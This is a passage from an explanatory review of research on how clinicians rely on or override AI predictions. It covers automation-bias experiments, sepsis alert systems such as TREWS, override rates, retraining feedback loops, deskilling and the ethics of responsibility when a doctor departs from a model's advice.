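Participants might have done better if they had found out what was wrong with each patient. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, gave doctors this kind of feedback in two experiments, with 105 and 118 participants. Each doctor saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to a new treatment and half as less sensitive. The doctor decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

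Recovery rates did not depend on the patients' labels. In the first experiment, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered. In the second, 70% recovered with or without the treatment. At the end, the doctors rated how effective the treatment was for each kind of patient, from 0 to 100. The researchers took the correct rating to be the difference between the two recovery rates, which was 50 in the first experiment and 0 in the second.

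| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled less sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: patients treated | 89% | 56% |
| Experiment 1: rated effectiveness (correct answer 50) | 69.5 | 51 |
| Experiment 2: patients treated | 78% | 37% |
| Experiment 2: rated effectiveness (correct answer 0) | 67.6 | 47.2 |

The doctors believed the labels in both experiments, and in the second they also believed that an ineffective treatment worked. Likelihood ratios can show how much the outcomes should have changed their beliefs.

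In the first experiment, the average doctor treated about 17 of the 30 patients labelled less sensitive, and about 12 of those 17 recovered. Suppose she expected 35% of them to recover. Each recovery is then twice as probable if the label is meaningless (70% against 35%), and each failure is 0.46 times as probable (30% against 65%). Twelve recoveries and five failures multiply the odds that the label is meaningless by 2¹² × 0.46⁵, or about 85. Even if she began 95% sure that the label was right, she should end up 82% sure that it was meaningless.

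But if she had expected 50% of them to recover, the same outcomes would multiply the odds by only about 4, and she should still be 81% sure that the label was right. The instructions said only that highly sensitive patients were more likely to improve, not how much more likely. Some of the doctors' faith in the labels was reasonable, because the outcomes of 17 patients cannot rule out a modest difference.

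The doctors' error in the second experiment is harder to excuse. The average doctor left about 25 patients untreated, and about 17 of them would have recovered. That result is several hundred thousand times more probable if untreated patients recover 70% of the time than if they recover 20% of the time, as in the first experiment. The doctors had overwhelming evidence that the treatment did little, yet they rated it almost as highly as the treatment that worked.

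They may have looked mainly at the patients they treated. Their ratings for the highly sensitive group were close to 70 in both experiments, and 70% of treated patients recovered. A doctor who took "effectiveness" to mean that percentage would have given a similar rating. This would be partly a misunderstanding of the scale, but it is also a mistake in judging a treatment, because it ignores what happens to untreated patients.

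A doctor's treatment choices also determine what she can learn. If she believes the label and withholds treatment from patients labelled less sensitive, she sees fewer of the recoveries that would prove the label wrong. If she treats nearly everyone, she cannot learn how patients do without treatment. In the second experiment, doctors who gave the useless treatment more often also rated it more highly.

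Vinas and colleagues accept that the doctors may have been sensibly deferring to an outside authority, since they knew nothing about the disease and had no reason to think the AI was untested. The doctors were also recruited through an online survey platform and reported their own profession. The pattern may not depend on the use of AI, because the researchers had earlier found it in lay people, in a study that did not stress that the labels came from an AI.

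### When the model withholds its prediction

If clinicians often follow wrong predictions, a hospital could try to hide those predictions. The simulation of emergency departments described earlier assumed that clinicians would act as if the model did not exist when its prediction was hidden. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption with 259 clinicians from nine US states.

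The clinicians read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, which can result from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease or several of these at once. For each condition, they decided whether to give the standard treatment. They assessed three patients without AI and then six with it. One group saw the model's scores for all three conditions. For the other group, the system hid the scores that were probably wrong and showed the message "the model defers to you". Before starting, clinicians in this second group had to confirm they understood that the message did not mean the patient was free of the condition.

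The table covers only the conditions for which the model was usually wrong. Its average accuracy on them was 10%.

| | No AI | Scores shown | Scores hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Had the condition but went untreated | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Did not have it but received treatment | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Showing the wrong scores lowered accuracy by 12 percentage points, and hiding them recovered five of those points. Hiding them almost eliminated the extra unnecessary treatment, but clinicians still failed to treat 42% of the patients who had the condition, about the same as when the scores were shown and more than the 31% without AI.

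The lost treatments matter more when missing a disease is worse than treating a patient needlessly. Suppose a missed case counts as three units of loss and an unnecessary treatment as one, as at Ruth's hospital. For 100 patients with a condition and 100 without it, the total loss is 133 units without AI, 178 with the wrong scores shown and 167 with them hidden. On this measure, hiding the scores undoes only about a quarter of the harm they cause.

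Jabbour and colleagues suggest two reasons for the missed treatments. Clinicians may have taken the message as a hint that the condition was absent, despite the check at the start, or the conditions that still had scores may have come to mind more easily than the one without. The order of the cases may also have had some effect, because the patients without AI always came first.

The system hid mostly wrong scores because the researchers knew the true diagnoses. They included some correct scores, about 11% of those hidden, to imitate an imperfect system, but a real system would probably make more mistakes. The deferral rule from the earlier section has the same weakness in practice. It compares the model's accuracy with the clinician's, which may change once she sees that the model has deferred.

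### Rejecting correct advice

These three studies focus on wrong advice. Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024), in *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, also measured what happens when the advice is right. Their 125 participants looked for bleeding in the brain on 50 head scans. Each person saw every scan in three separate sessions, once without AI, once with the AI's answer, and once with both the answer and annotations on the scan. The study has since appeared in *The Lancet Digital Health*. Yesil (2026), in *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans*, reports that 50 participants were radiologists and 75 were less experienced readers, and that the AI was correct on 80% of the scans.

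Rejecting correct advice lowered performance more than following wrong advice did. Rejecting correct advice was associated with high uncertainty, so participants seem to have done it mostly on scans they found difficult.

This result depends partly on how often the AI was right. Let r be the share of advice that is right, u the share of right advice a clinician rejects, and o the share of wrong advice she follows. For a yes-or-no question,

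share of wrong answers = r × u + (1 − r) × o

Suppose a clinician rejects 15% of correct advice and follows half of the wrong advice. If the AI is right 80% of the time, she makes 12 mistakes per 100 scans by rejecting correct advice and 10 by following wrong advice. If it is right only half the time, the figures are 7.5 and 25. Although she responds to advice the same way in both cases, rejecting correct advice causes more mistakes in the first case and following wrong advice causes more in the second. The last block of the heart-sound trial contained no correct advice, so only the second kind of mistake was possible.

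Clinicians also reject good advice on material other than brain scans. *Calibrating Reliance* describes simulations in which more than 300 medical professionals judged knee scans, heart tracings and other material before seeing an AI's answer. The AI improved their accuracy by only two percentage points on average, and ignoring good advice was more common and more damaging than following bad advice.

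Annotations made participants in the brain-scan study less likely to reject correct advice. They also raised performance and confidence, particularly on difficult scans that did show bleeding. Yesil reports an odds ratio of 1.84 for a correct diagnosis with correct, annotated advice compared with no AI. A reader who diagnosed about 80% of such scans correctly alone would diagnose about 88% correctly with that advice. Because the comparison is with no AI, only part of this gain comes from the annotations. Participants read each scan about two seconds faster, but this difference could be due to chance.

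### How well the remedies work

The evidence for having clinicians judge a case before seeing the AI's output is mixed at best. Apart from the heart-sound trial, the meta-analysis *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* found larger benefits when clinicians saw the case and the output together than when they judged first. In the previous section's trial of diagnostic second opinions, doctors who judged first did no better than those who saw the AI's output first. However, AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports on a mammography study whose researchers call for an unaided first reading and a written record of it.

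If clinicians record their own judgements before seeing the model's advice, a hospital can check whether those judgements add anything to the model's predictions, and whether clinicians' answers get better or worse after they see the advice. Judging first may also help to preserve diagnostic skill. These are reasons to have clinicians judge first at least some of the time, even if it does not prevent automation bias.

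Explanations often make people more willing to follow advice without making them better at telling good advice from bad. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations raised the share of correct advice that participants followed from 70% to 75%. Participants overrode wrong advice 40% of the time without explanations and 38% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. Explanations with this effect improve average accuracy if the AI is usually right, but they don't help people reject its wrong advice.

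Other studies of explanations point in different directions:

- HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* describes a 2026 study of skin diagnosis in which clinicians did best when they saw the prediction without any explanation.
- Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, found that explanations helped some of ten sonographers estimate the age of a fetus and made others worse. Their confidence rose, but they relied on the model as much as before.
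- *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* covers an experiment with language models in which step-by-step reasoning gave the best results, while lists of possible diagnoses led radiologists to follow more wrong suggestions.
- In *Eye-tracking of clinician behaviour with explainable AI decision support*, intensive care doctors in a simulated unit paid as much attention to the explanations of safe drug doses as to those of unsafe ones.

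The brain-scan annotations may have worked better than written explanations because readers can check them. A mark on a scan shows readers where to look for blood themselves, while a fluent paragraph mostly gives them reasons to agree. This would fit the earlier experiments with concept models, in which people corrected the visible features of sparrows more successfully than the vague features of emails. But no study here directly compares the two kinds of explanation.

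These experiments offer little direct support for showing clinicians the model's uncertainty. Schlicker and colleagues recommend it but did not test it. Clinicians in the respiratory failure study saw scores from 0 to 100 and still followed wrong ones, but those scores were not calibrated probabilities. The researchers had rescaled them so that 50 marked the boundary between a positive and a negative prediction, even for a disease that only 8% of patients had. Calibrated probabilities might have worked better, but they would be of little use in a malfunction like the one in the heart-sound trial if the failing model assigned high probabilities to its wrong answers.

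Hiding predictions has the clearest evidence of a partial benefit, because the respiratory failure study tested the full sequence from message to treatment decision. But Jabbour and colleagues ran statistical comparisons only between each group and the clinicians' unaided decisions, so the recovery of five percentage points is uncertain. A hospital that hides predictions should count missed treatments separately from unnecessary ones.

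The evidence for training is mostly indirect. When the system hid its wrong scores, clinicians who had used such tools before returned to their unaided accuracy of 61%, while clinicians new to such tools were 55% accurate, compared with 64% unaided. Experience may have taught the first group what a missing score means. But that group was also older and included a higher share of physicians, as opposed to nurse practitioners or physician assistants, and the researchers did not test the difference for significance. The 223 doctors in the treatment experiments received feedback after every decision and still trusted the labels. So training probably has to both tell clinicians when they were wrong and teach them what to compare, such as how untreated patients fare.

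### Laboratory conditions and clinical ones

Some features of these experiments make wrong predictions easier to catch than they would be on a ward. The researchers made the AI wrong often, in 10% to 100% of cases. If a real model is wrong for one in 25 patients, a clinician may work a whole shift without seeing an error, and long experience with a reliable system can make clinicians less watchful. Participants also had no other patients waiting, could replay a heart sound as often as they liked, and had no colleague to object when they disagreed with the AI.

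Duke Health's *Comment* summarises a 2026 argument that real oversight requires knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and a practical way to intervene. The experimental setting gave participants the last three almost automatically. They lacked accurate knowledge of the system, and in the heart-sound trial the researchers had deliberately misinformed them about it. Clinicians on a busy ward may lack all four conditions.

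Other features of these experiments make errors harder to catch than they would be in practice. Participants in the heart-sound experiment could not examine the patient or check the blood pressure, and participants judging an invented disease had no experience of it to draw on. At the bedside, a sign such as Ruth's mottled skin might make a clinician doubt a low score. Like the experiments on correcting a model's findings, these experiments mostly tested how well people re-examined the evidence the model had used.

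Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers may be better placed to detect a failing model than doctors treating patients under time pressure. If the heart-sound AI's accuracy fell from 90% to 60%, one doctor hearing ten recordings would notice little. A hospital that checked 100 recordings against confirmed diagnoses would expect about 40 errors instead of 10.

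## What happens in hospitals that use these models

Sepsis alerts are useful for studying how clinicians respond to predictions on the ward, because some hospitals record what the clinician did about each alert.

### Confirming or dismissing a TREWS alert

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University built the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) using five years of records from three hospitals. It recalculates a patient's risk of sepsis as new measurements reach the record. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield et al., 2022) describes its use in a 285-bed American hospital. When an alert appears, the doctor opens a page and confirms that the patient has sepsis, dismisses the alert, or pauses it until more information is available. Pausing would suit a patient like Ruth while her lactate result is pending. But none of the three choices lets the doctor enter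 a fact such as the shivering that Ruth's daughter described.

The page also lists the measurements behind the alert and stars the most important ones. The software chooses them by replacing each measurement with the population average and ranking the measurements by how much the predicted risk changes. If replacing Ruth's pulse of 112 with an average pulse lowered her predicted risk more than any other replacement, her pulse would get a star.

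At the clinicians' suggestion, this version waited for a sign of organ dysfunction before raising an alert. The alerts came later, but doctors could check them at the bedside. Henry and colleagues think doctors would reject predictions that came too early to verify, and would then trust the system less.

Their interviews with 13 doctors and seven nurses support this. The doctors valued what they could learn from seeing the patient, and one in the emergency department said the system "can't help you with what it can't see." Most could not explain how the model differed from the simple rules it had replaced, but this did not put them off. They had little time for the more advanced features, such as the stars, so the stars probably did little to help them spot wrong alerts. The interviews covered a single hospital, and at least one of the paper's authors is affiliated with Bayesian Health, the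 company that now sells the technology.

Over two years, TREWS screened 469,419 patient visits at five hospitals and raised 31,591 alerts. Clinicians evaluated 89% of these, and 73% within three hours. Users of most such systems respond to only 6% to 45% of alerts. Clinicians confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated.

### Did prompt confirmation save lives?

Adams and colleagues published the main study of TREWS and patient outcomes in 2022. It followed 6,877 patients with sepsis whose alert came before their first antibiotic. After adjustment for differences between the patients, the in-hospital death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower (a relative reduction of 18.7%) among those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than among the rest.

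Every patient in this comparison had an alert, so the study compares quick responses with slow ones, not hospitals with and without TREWS. Something else may also explain both a slow response and a death. Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* gives the example of an overwhelmed care team, which might take longer to confirm the alert and also give worse care.

Suppose that confirming an alert saves nobody, and that 1,000 patients with sepsis are split evenly between well-staffed and overstretched shifts. On the well-staffed shifts, clinicians confirm 90% of alerts within three hours, and 14% of patients die. On the overstretched shifts, they confirm 30% of alerts within three hours, and 20% of patients die. Of the 600 patients whose alerts are confirmed promptly, 93 (15.5%) die. Of the other 400, 77 (19%) die. Prompt confirmation appears to cut deaths by about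 a fifth, close to the published figure, although in this example it has no effect.

Adjustment can't remove this distortion if the records don't show how stretched the team was. The bias could also run the other way if clinicians respond fastest to the patients who look sickest. Those patients die more often, which would hide part of a real benefit. The study is therefore compatible with a worthwhile effect of prompt confirmation, but can't establish its size.

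Later accounts often omit this caution. Healthcare Dive quotes the company's summary that patients were 18% less likely to die when clinicians acted on its alerts in time. An October 2026 article, *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, calls the study a trial, although nobody assigned patients to a quick or slow response.

### Evidence since 2022

Cleveland Clinic (2025) reported a tenfold drop in false alerts with Bayesian Health's platform, a 46% rise in identified cases and a sevenfold rise in cases flagged before antibiotics were given. These are the hospital's own figures about alerts, and they don't show whether more patients survived. The FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026) records the April 2026 US clearance as "substantially equivalent", which means comparable to a device already on the market, so the clearance doesn't show whether more patients survived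 either.

A randomized comparison avoids the problem of the overstretched shift because chance decides which patients or groups of staff get the alerts. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a 2025 review, describes one in a Thai emergency department. With machine-learning alerts, 68% of patients with sepsis received antibiotics within an hour, compared with about 60% under standard care. This is better evidence that alerts change what clinicians do. It is less certain how many lives faster treatment saves, since the international guideline panel rated the evidence for its antibiotic time limits as very low certainty.

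A 2024 meta-analysis, *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, found that across 18 studies, patients in departments with an alert system were 19% less likely to die than patients in departments without one (risk ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.71 to 0.91). Their risk of admission to intensive care was about the same. Part of the difference in deaths may come from the staff retraining that often accompanies new alerts.

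In some hospitals, alerts call the emergency team automatically instead of waiting for a clinician to act, though the team still has to decide what to do when it arrives. Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, summarises a study of these alerts by Nahass and colleagues. The team came more often, and fewer inpatients died. If the association is causal, some of the benefit of an alert may come from getting a skilled person to the bedside, whatever the ward staff think of the prediction.

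Few other tools have any evidence of this kind. Of the 11 studies in the 2025 sepsis review, only three measured anything beyond diagnostic accuracy. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) searched trial registers and publications for every AI device that the FDA had cleared by December 2025. Only 34 were linked to a registered prospective trial, and three had a study of outcomes such as death, illness or readmission. Three is very few, even though the search may have missed trials registered outside the United States and some devices, such as software that only sharpens images, would not be expected to lower death rates.

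### What an override rate can show

A hospital that logs how clinicians respond to alerts can calculate an override rate, the share of alerts that clinicians decide against. For TREWS, this rate was at most 62% of evaluated alerts, because clinicians confirmed 38% and may only have paused some of the others.

A high override rate can be what a hospital should want. At one setting of the updated Epic sepsis model, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. If each patient set off one alert, a clinician who never made a mistake would override 74% to 87% of the alerts. A rate near zero would be more worrying, since it could mean that clinicians were accepting false alarms.

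The table shows two invented hospitals. In each, clinicians dismiss 62 of 100 alerts and correctly confirm the other 38.

| Why the clinician dismissed the alert | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| The patient did not have sepsis | 50 | 30 |
| The team was already treating the sepsis | 10 | 14 |
| The team missed the sepsis | 2 | 18 |
| All dismissed alerts | 62 | 62 |

The first row contains model errors that clinicians corrected, the second contains duplicates, which are annoying but harmless, and the third contains patients whom the alert could have helped. Hospitals A and B have the same override rate, but clinicians at hospital A recognise sepsis in 48 of the 50 flagged patients who have it, while those at hospital B recognise it in 52 of 70.

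Telling the two hospitals apart requires finding out what happened to the patients whose alerts were dismissed. The clinician's response can't replace this follow-up, because if the hospital counts an alert as correct only when a clinician confirms it, every dismissed alert counts as a false alarm, including those for the 18 missed patients. The TREWS figure of 38% has this limitation because it is the share that clinicians confirmed.

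A fair review would give doctors the patient's later record without telling them how the first clinician responded. It should also include some confirmed alerts. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) recommends both precautions for checking AI systems that grade clinical text, and points out that two judges who agree may have made the same mistake. A model and a clinician who agree about sepsis may also have made the same mistake.

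Alert logs also omit overrides in which clinicians treat a patient the model didn't flag, so a hospital that studies only responses to alerts would overlook much of what its clinicians contribute. Ruth's 20% is below her hospital's threshold, so the system raises no alert. If her clinician notices the mottled skin and gives antibiotics, the clinician has overridden the model, but the alert log doesn't record it. TREWS detected 82% of sepsis cases, so clinicians had to recognise the other 18% without an alert.

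*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic sepsis model's alerts in 2023. Not every unanswered alert is an override, because a clinician who never read an alert did not decide against it. This figure shows inattention, heavy workload or accumulated distrust, not judgement about individual patients.

Override rates still help hospitals decide where to look for problems. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, a 2026 review, recommends monitoring them alongside calibration, false alarms, patient outcomes and results for different groups of patients. If doctors on one ward suddenly dismiss twice as many alerts, the model may be failing there, or a new senior doctor may distrust it. In Pulse+IT, Dr Luckraj, a former chief medical officer of Healthdirect Australia, describes feedback from clinicians'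 overrides as one of the most valuable safeguards in its AI-supported triage service.

Feedback to clinicians could help too. When Henry and colleagues asked clinicians what would persuade them to act before symptoms appeared, some said seeing a patient turn out to have sepsis after they had dismissed the alert. Hospitals can give this feedback only if they follow up on dismissed alerts, and the treatment experiments in the previous section suggest that it isn't always enough.

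### Use that falls during a shift

Clinicians can disregard a model by not opening it, as well as by overriding it. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a four-week study of SHAKED, a decision-support system built on several large language models. The study followed 1,138 patients in two parallel emergency units, only one of which had the system. Expert reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, and the researchers found no adverse events.

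Doctors nevertheless used the software less as their shifts went on. Each additional hour reduced the odds that a doctor would open it by 28%. If that reduction held throughout, a doctor who opened it for half of her patients at the start of a shift would open it for 21% after four hours and 7% after eight.

Yesil also reports that use fell from 68% to 30% across the study period and attributes the decline to fatigue. Tiredness within a shift doesn't explain a decline over weeks, because doctors start each shift afresh. The novelty may have worn off, or doctors may have learned which cases the system helped with. The odds that they used it were about three times as high for radiology consultations. Even within a shift, tiredness isn't the only thing that changes, since later on a doctor may also be busier or may already have a plan for most of her patients.

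Patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units. The time needed for a consultation was 9.4 minutes shorter with SHAKED, but this difference could be due to chance. Because use was so low, the study can't show what the system would achieve if doctors opened it consistently.

Hospitals have had better results from some other tools. *Emergency department triaging decisions supported by artificial intelligence (AI)* (Xi, 2026) describes a study by Taylor and colleagues in which nurses with an AI triage tool were better at identifying patients who needed critical care, and patients moved through the department faster. Nurses have to triage every patient, so a prediction that appears during triage may be harder to forget than a program the doctor has to open.

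The fall in SHAKED's use suggests a second risk besides automation bias. A tired doctor may follow a bad prediction she sees, but she may also miss a good one because she never opens the program. A hospital that measures performance only when doctors consult the system will miss the second problem.

### Oversight after the launch

Clinicians usually have the most influence over a model before it goes live. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects involved clinicians in development and testing, but none of the studies reported a formal mechanism for clinicians to oversee the system after deployment.

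The evidence doesn't fully support Yesil's conclusion that oversight vanishes once the software is in use, because a paper about a launch may not mention a committee that meets every month. The TREWS team did provide some oversight by attending staff meetings and adding a button for questions about the system's behaviour. But the button only helps if busy clinicians notice a pattern and report it, and the heart-sound experiment suggests that many won't notice.

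Even a committee with good data would have trouble knowing when to act. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a 2026 review of earlier reviews, calls for research on which measurements should trigger a response, and on how to check calibration when hospitals learn outcomes late or for only a few patients.

### When success makes a model look wrong

Even a hospital with plenty of outcome data can misjudge a model, because a model that improves treatment starts to overpredict. Suppose a well-calibrated model gives each of 100 patients a 40% risk of needing intensive care within two days. Its alerts lead to earlier treatment, which halves the risk, so only 20 patients need intensive care instead of 40.

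If the hospital retrains the model on these records, it will predict 20% for such patients. If the alert threshold is 25%, the next 100 patients will set off no alert and get no early treatment, and 40 of them will need intensive care. Retraining on the newest records would then restore the 40% prediction and start the cycle again.

A diagnosis can go wrong in the same way. If an alert prompts Ruth's doctor to give antibiotics before her organs begin to fail, her record may never meet the definition of sepsis. The hospital would then count a successful alert as a false alarm, and retraining on her record would push the model toward predicting no sepsis in patients like her.

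Training a model on clinicians' responses can also teach it their mistakes. Suppose 40 of 100 flagged patients have sepsis, and clinicians recognise 30 of them but miss the ten who have no fever. If developers treat the clinicians' answers as correct diagnoses, the model learns that patients without a fever don't have sepsis, and it stops flagging the patients for whom clinicians most need help. Automation bias adds the opposite error, because each false alarm that a clinician confirms enters the training data as a case of sepsis. TREWS also learns from clinicians' behaviour over time, so a careless response could affect more than one patient.

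The problem remains if an AI judge replaces the clinician. Abou Mrad and colleagues describe software that writes up a consultation but leaves out the advice to seek emergency care if chest pain returns. If the judge misses such omissions and developers keep whichever version it scores highest, the omissions may become more common while the scores improve. They propose testing each new version on cases not used to develop it, with assessors independent of the judge. For a sepsis model, those cases would need diagnoses that did not depend on the clinician's response to the alert.

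The hospital in the intensive care example can't tell from its records alone why the rate fell from 40% to 20%. Treatment may have improved, the patients may have been healthier, or the model may have become inaccurate. The hospital could find out by introducing alerts on different wards in random order and comparing wards that have alerts with wards that don't have them yet. It should also store each prediction as it stood before anyone acted, along with whether a clinician saw it and what treatment followed. Developers need this information to estimate a patient's risk without treatment, which should have stayed at 40%.

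### Evidence on loss of skill

Clinicians can judge a prediction only if they keep the skills to do so. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for a loss of skill at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 to find bowel polyps. After that, the date of the examination determined whether the doctor used AI. For examinations without AI, the researchers compared how often doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in the three months before and the three months after the change.

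That share fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors were all experienced, so they had already learned to work alone.

The study's weakness is its before-and-after design, which had no comparison group of centres without AI. Critics pointed out that total colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, so the doctors may have been rushed or tired. With AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, also below the earlier unaided figure. This could mean the AI only partly made up for lost skill, but a heavier workload or a change in the patients would also have lowered detection rates both with and without AI.

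Three months is also a short time to lose a skill that took years to learn. The doctors may instead have become less attentive when the AI was off because they had got used to it pointing things out. That would harm patients just as much, but it might be easier to reverse. A study could distinguish between these explanations by retesting the same doctors after several weeks without AI.

Other support for the concern is mostly opinion. One clinician told Henry and colleagues that some people let a tool decide and "stop assessing", and claimed to have seen it happen. Shahaf (2026), writing for the Israeli news site ynet, reports a similar warning from Shahar Shelly, who developed SHAKED. Shelly proposes designing such systems so that the doctor must complete one step of each decision unaided. *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* (Diaz, 2026) reports that hospitals are already adopting safeguards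 to preserve doctors' skills and independent judgement.

A hospital would find it hard to tell from its alert logs if its clinicians had become worse at recognising false alarms. They would dismiss fewer alerts, so the override rate would fall, but it would also fall if the model had improved.

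## Responsibility, fairness and the patient's interests

A hospital that investigates every override may still not know who should be held responsible for those that harm patients. More data won't settle this, because people can agree on how often clinicians are right but disagree about what a clinician owes her patient when her conclusion differs from the model's.

Their positions can be compared using one case. Tom, another invented patient, is 58 and comes to the emergency department feverish and short of breath. Without his blood count, the model would put his probability of sepsis at 20%. But his white cell count is very high, which multiplies the odds by 6 and raises the probability to 60%. The hospital's threshold is 25%, so an alert recommends antibiotics. When the doctor asks about medicines, Tom says he has been taking steroid tablets left over from an old asthma attack. Steroids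 can raise the count without infection, so the doctor decides the high count is almost no evidence of sepsis in Tom. She goes back to the 20% estimate, overrides the alert and keeps him under close observation.

The override spares Tom unnecessary antibiotics if he has a chest virus, but delays his treatment by hours if he has sepsis. That delay wouldn't prove that the doctor decided badly. If her 20% estimate was right, waiting was still the better choice on average, because 20% is below the hospital's threshold. But she did decide badly if she could easily have discovered that Tom was mistaken, for example because the box in his bag contained hay fever tablets.

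How sure of his account does she need to be? Suppose the probability of sepsis is 20% if Tom is right about the tablets and 60% if he isn't, and let q be the chance that he isn't. Her estimate should then be

20% + q × 40%

which is below 25% only if q is below 12.5%. She needs to be more than 87.5% sure, so she should look in the bag.

### Answering for the decision

Andrew Parsons of the University of Virginia and Adam Rodman of Harvard, both doctors, argue that clinicians must take responsibility for treatment decisions however accurate AI becomes. UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) summarises their commentary in the *Annals of Internal Medicine*. They accept that AI can already match or exceed doctors at some tasks, such as diagnosing from written cases. But they argue that deciding how to act on a diagnosis has no single correct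 answer, because it means choosing which risks a particular patient should accept. Patients often differ from the people in the trials behind a guideline, or want something the trials did not measure. A doctor who departs from the textbook answer for such a reason may be practising good medicine, "and someone must answer for that deviation."

If Tom has sepsis, his doctor has to tell him that his treatment came late, explain why she waited, and accept the consequences, none of which a model can do. If he has only a virus, she is just as answerable, though nobody is likely to ask her for an explanation. The position establishes who is answerable in both cases, but not whether she was right to override the model.

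Parsons and Rodman also suggest that clinicians decide differently from a system because they will answer for the result and expect to see the patient again. Accountability may not improve their decisions, however. A doctor who fears a complaint might give Tom antibiotics to protect herself, even if she estimates that his risk is too low to justify them.

Another objection is that doctors can't fairly be held responsible for a decision shaped by a model they did not design and can't inspect. Physicians in the focus groups of *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* accepted that responsibility stays with them, but pointed out that they don't control how the systems work. The patients were firmer about the physician's responsibility, and one said, "There has to be a physician behind it."

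*Find the Gap* responds that a doctor who misses a diagnosis without any AI may not know why, even in hindsight. Nobody doubts that she must answer for it, although her answer may show that she was not to blame. A doctor can therefore be answerable without being at fault. Tom's doctor is answerable in both versions, but she is at fault only if she should have checked the tablets. Parsons and Rodman add that a doctor truly owns a decision only if she still reasons about it, so approving alerts without reading them is not enough.

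### The case for making clinicians justify an override

The opposing position is based on accuracy. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) traces it through the work of several philosophers. Bjerring and Busch argue that a doctor who takes seriously her duty to believe what the evidence best supports will align her verdict with that of a superior AI. They regret the effect on patient-centred care. They accept that a doctor's practical know-how may excuse departing from the AI's verdict, but she has to make the case for it.

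Grote and Berens consider a dermatologist and an algorithm that diagnose the same skin lesion differently but with similar confidence. The dermatologist can't examine the algorithm's reasoning. Grote and Berens think deferring to the algorithm would seem reasonable, since it probably learned from the opinions of several experts.

Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, state this position best because they explain where the burden of justification comes from. When two equally qualified doctors disagree about the same evidence, each has reason to be less confident. The doctor in charge can't just dismiss her colleague's opinion, but the two can exchange reasons until they find where they differ. An AI system gives her no reasons to challenge, so she must either accept a recommendation she can't confirm or reject it without being able to explain fully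 why it was wrong. Kempt and Nagel therefore propose a "rule of disagreement", under which she needs another doctor's opinion only if the AI contradicts her initial diagnosis.

Tom's doctor can justify her override unusually well. She knows which fact the model lacked and which number that fact changes, so even someone who thinks the model is generally better has little reason to object. The arguments for deference depend on doctor and model using much the same evidence, and here they don't. If the tablets turn out to be for hay fever, she had a reason but did not check it. The rule of disagreement might have saved Tom then, since a colleague hearing the story could well have asked to see the box.

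#### What the rule would catch

The rule's value depends on whether the doctor and the model make the same mistakes. Suppose the doctor answers a yes-or-no question correctly for 80 of 100 patients and the model does so for 90.

| | Errors unrelated | Errors often shared |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor and model disagree, so a colleague reviews | 26 | 14 |
| Both wrong, so nobody reviews | 2 | 8 |
| Both right | 72 | 78 |

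The rule sends 18 of the doctor's 20 mistakes to a colleague if the doctor's errors are unrelated to the model's, but only 12 if the two are often wrong about the same patients. A model that learned from doctors' diagnoses may well share their mistakes.

Jongsma and Sand (2022), in *Agree to disagree*, object to the rule because of patients in the middle row. A doctor and an AI can agree for different reasons, or by coincidence, so a doctor who treats the AI's agreement as confirmation must also justify doing so. They reject the rule partly because requiring a second doctor for both agreement and disagreement would eliminate the time savings. Their logic is fair, but the table suggests that hospitals needn't treat agreement and disagreement alike. If errors are unrelated, reviewing the 74 agreements would uncover just two more mistakes. A hospital could review a random sample of agreements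 to find out which column of the table applies to it.

The rule also depends on whether the doctor or the AI gives a diagnosis first. A doctor who sees the AI's answer before forming her own may fit her diagnosis to it, and then no disagreement appears. Kempt and Nagel's *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions* (2021) acknowledges this danger and suggests software that responds only after the doctor has entered a diagnosis, along with an appeal to doctors' professional ethics.

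#### Taking the clinician out

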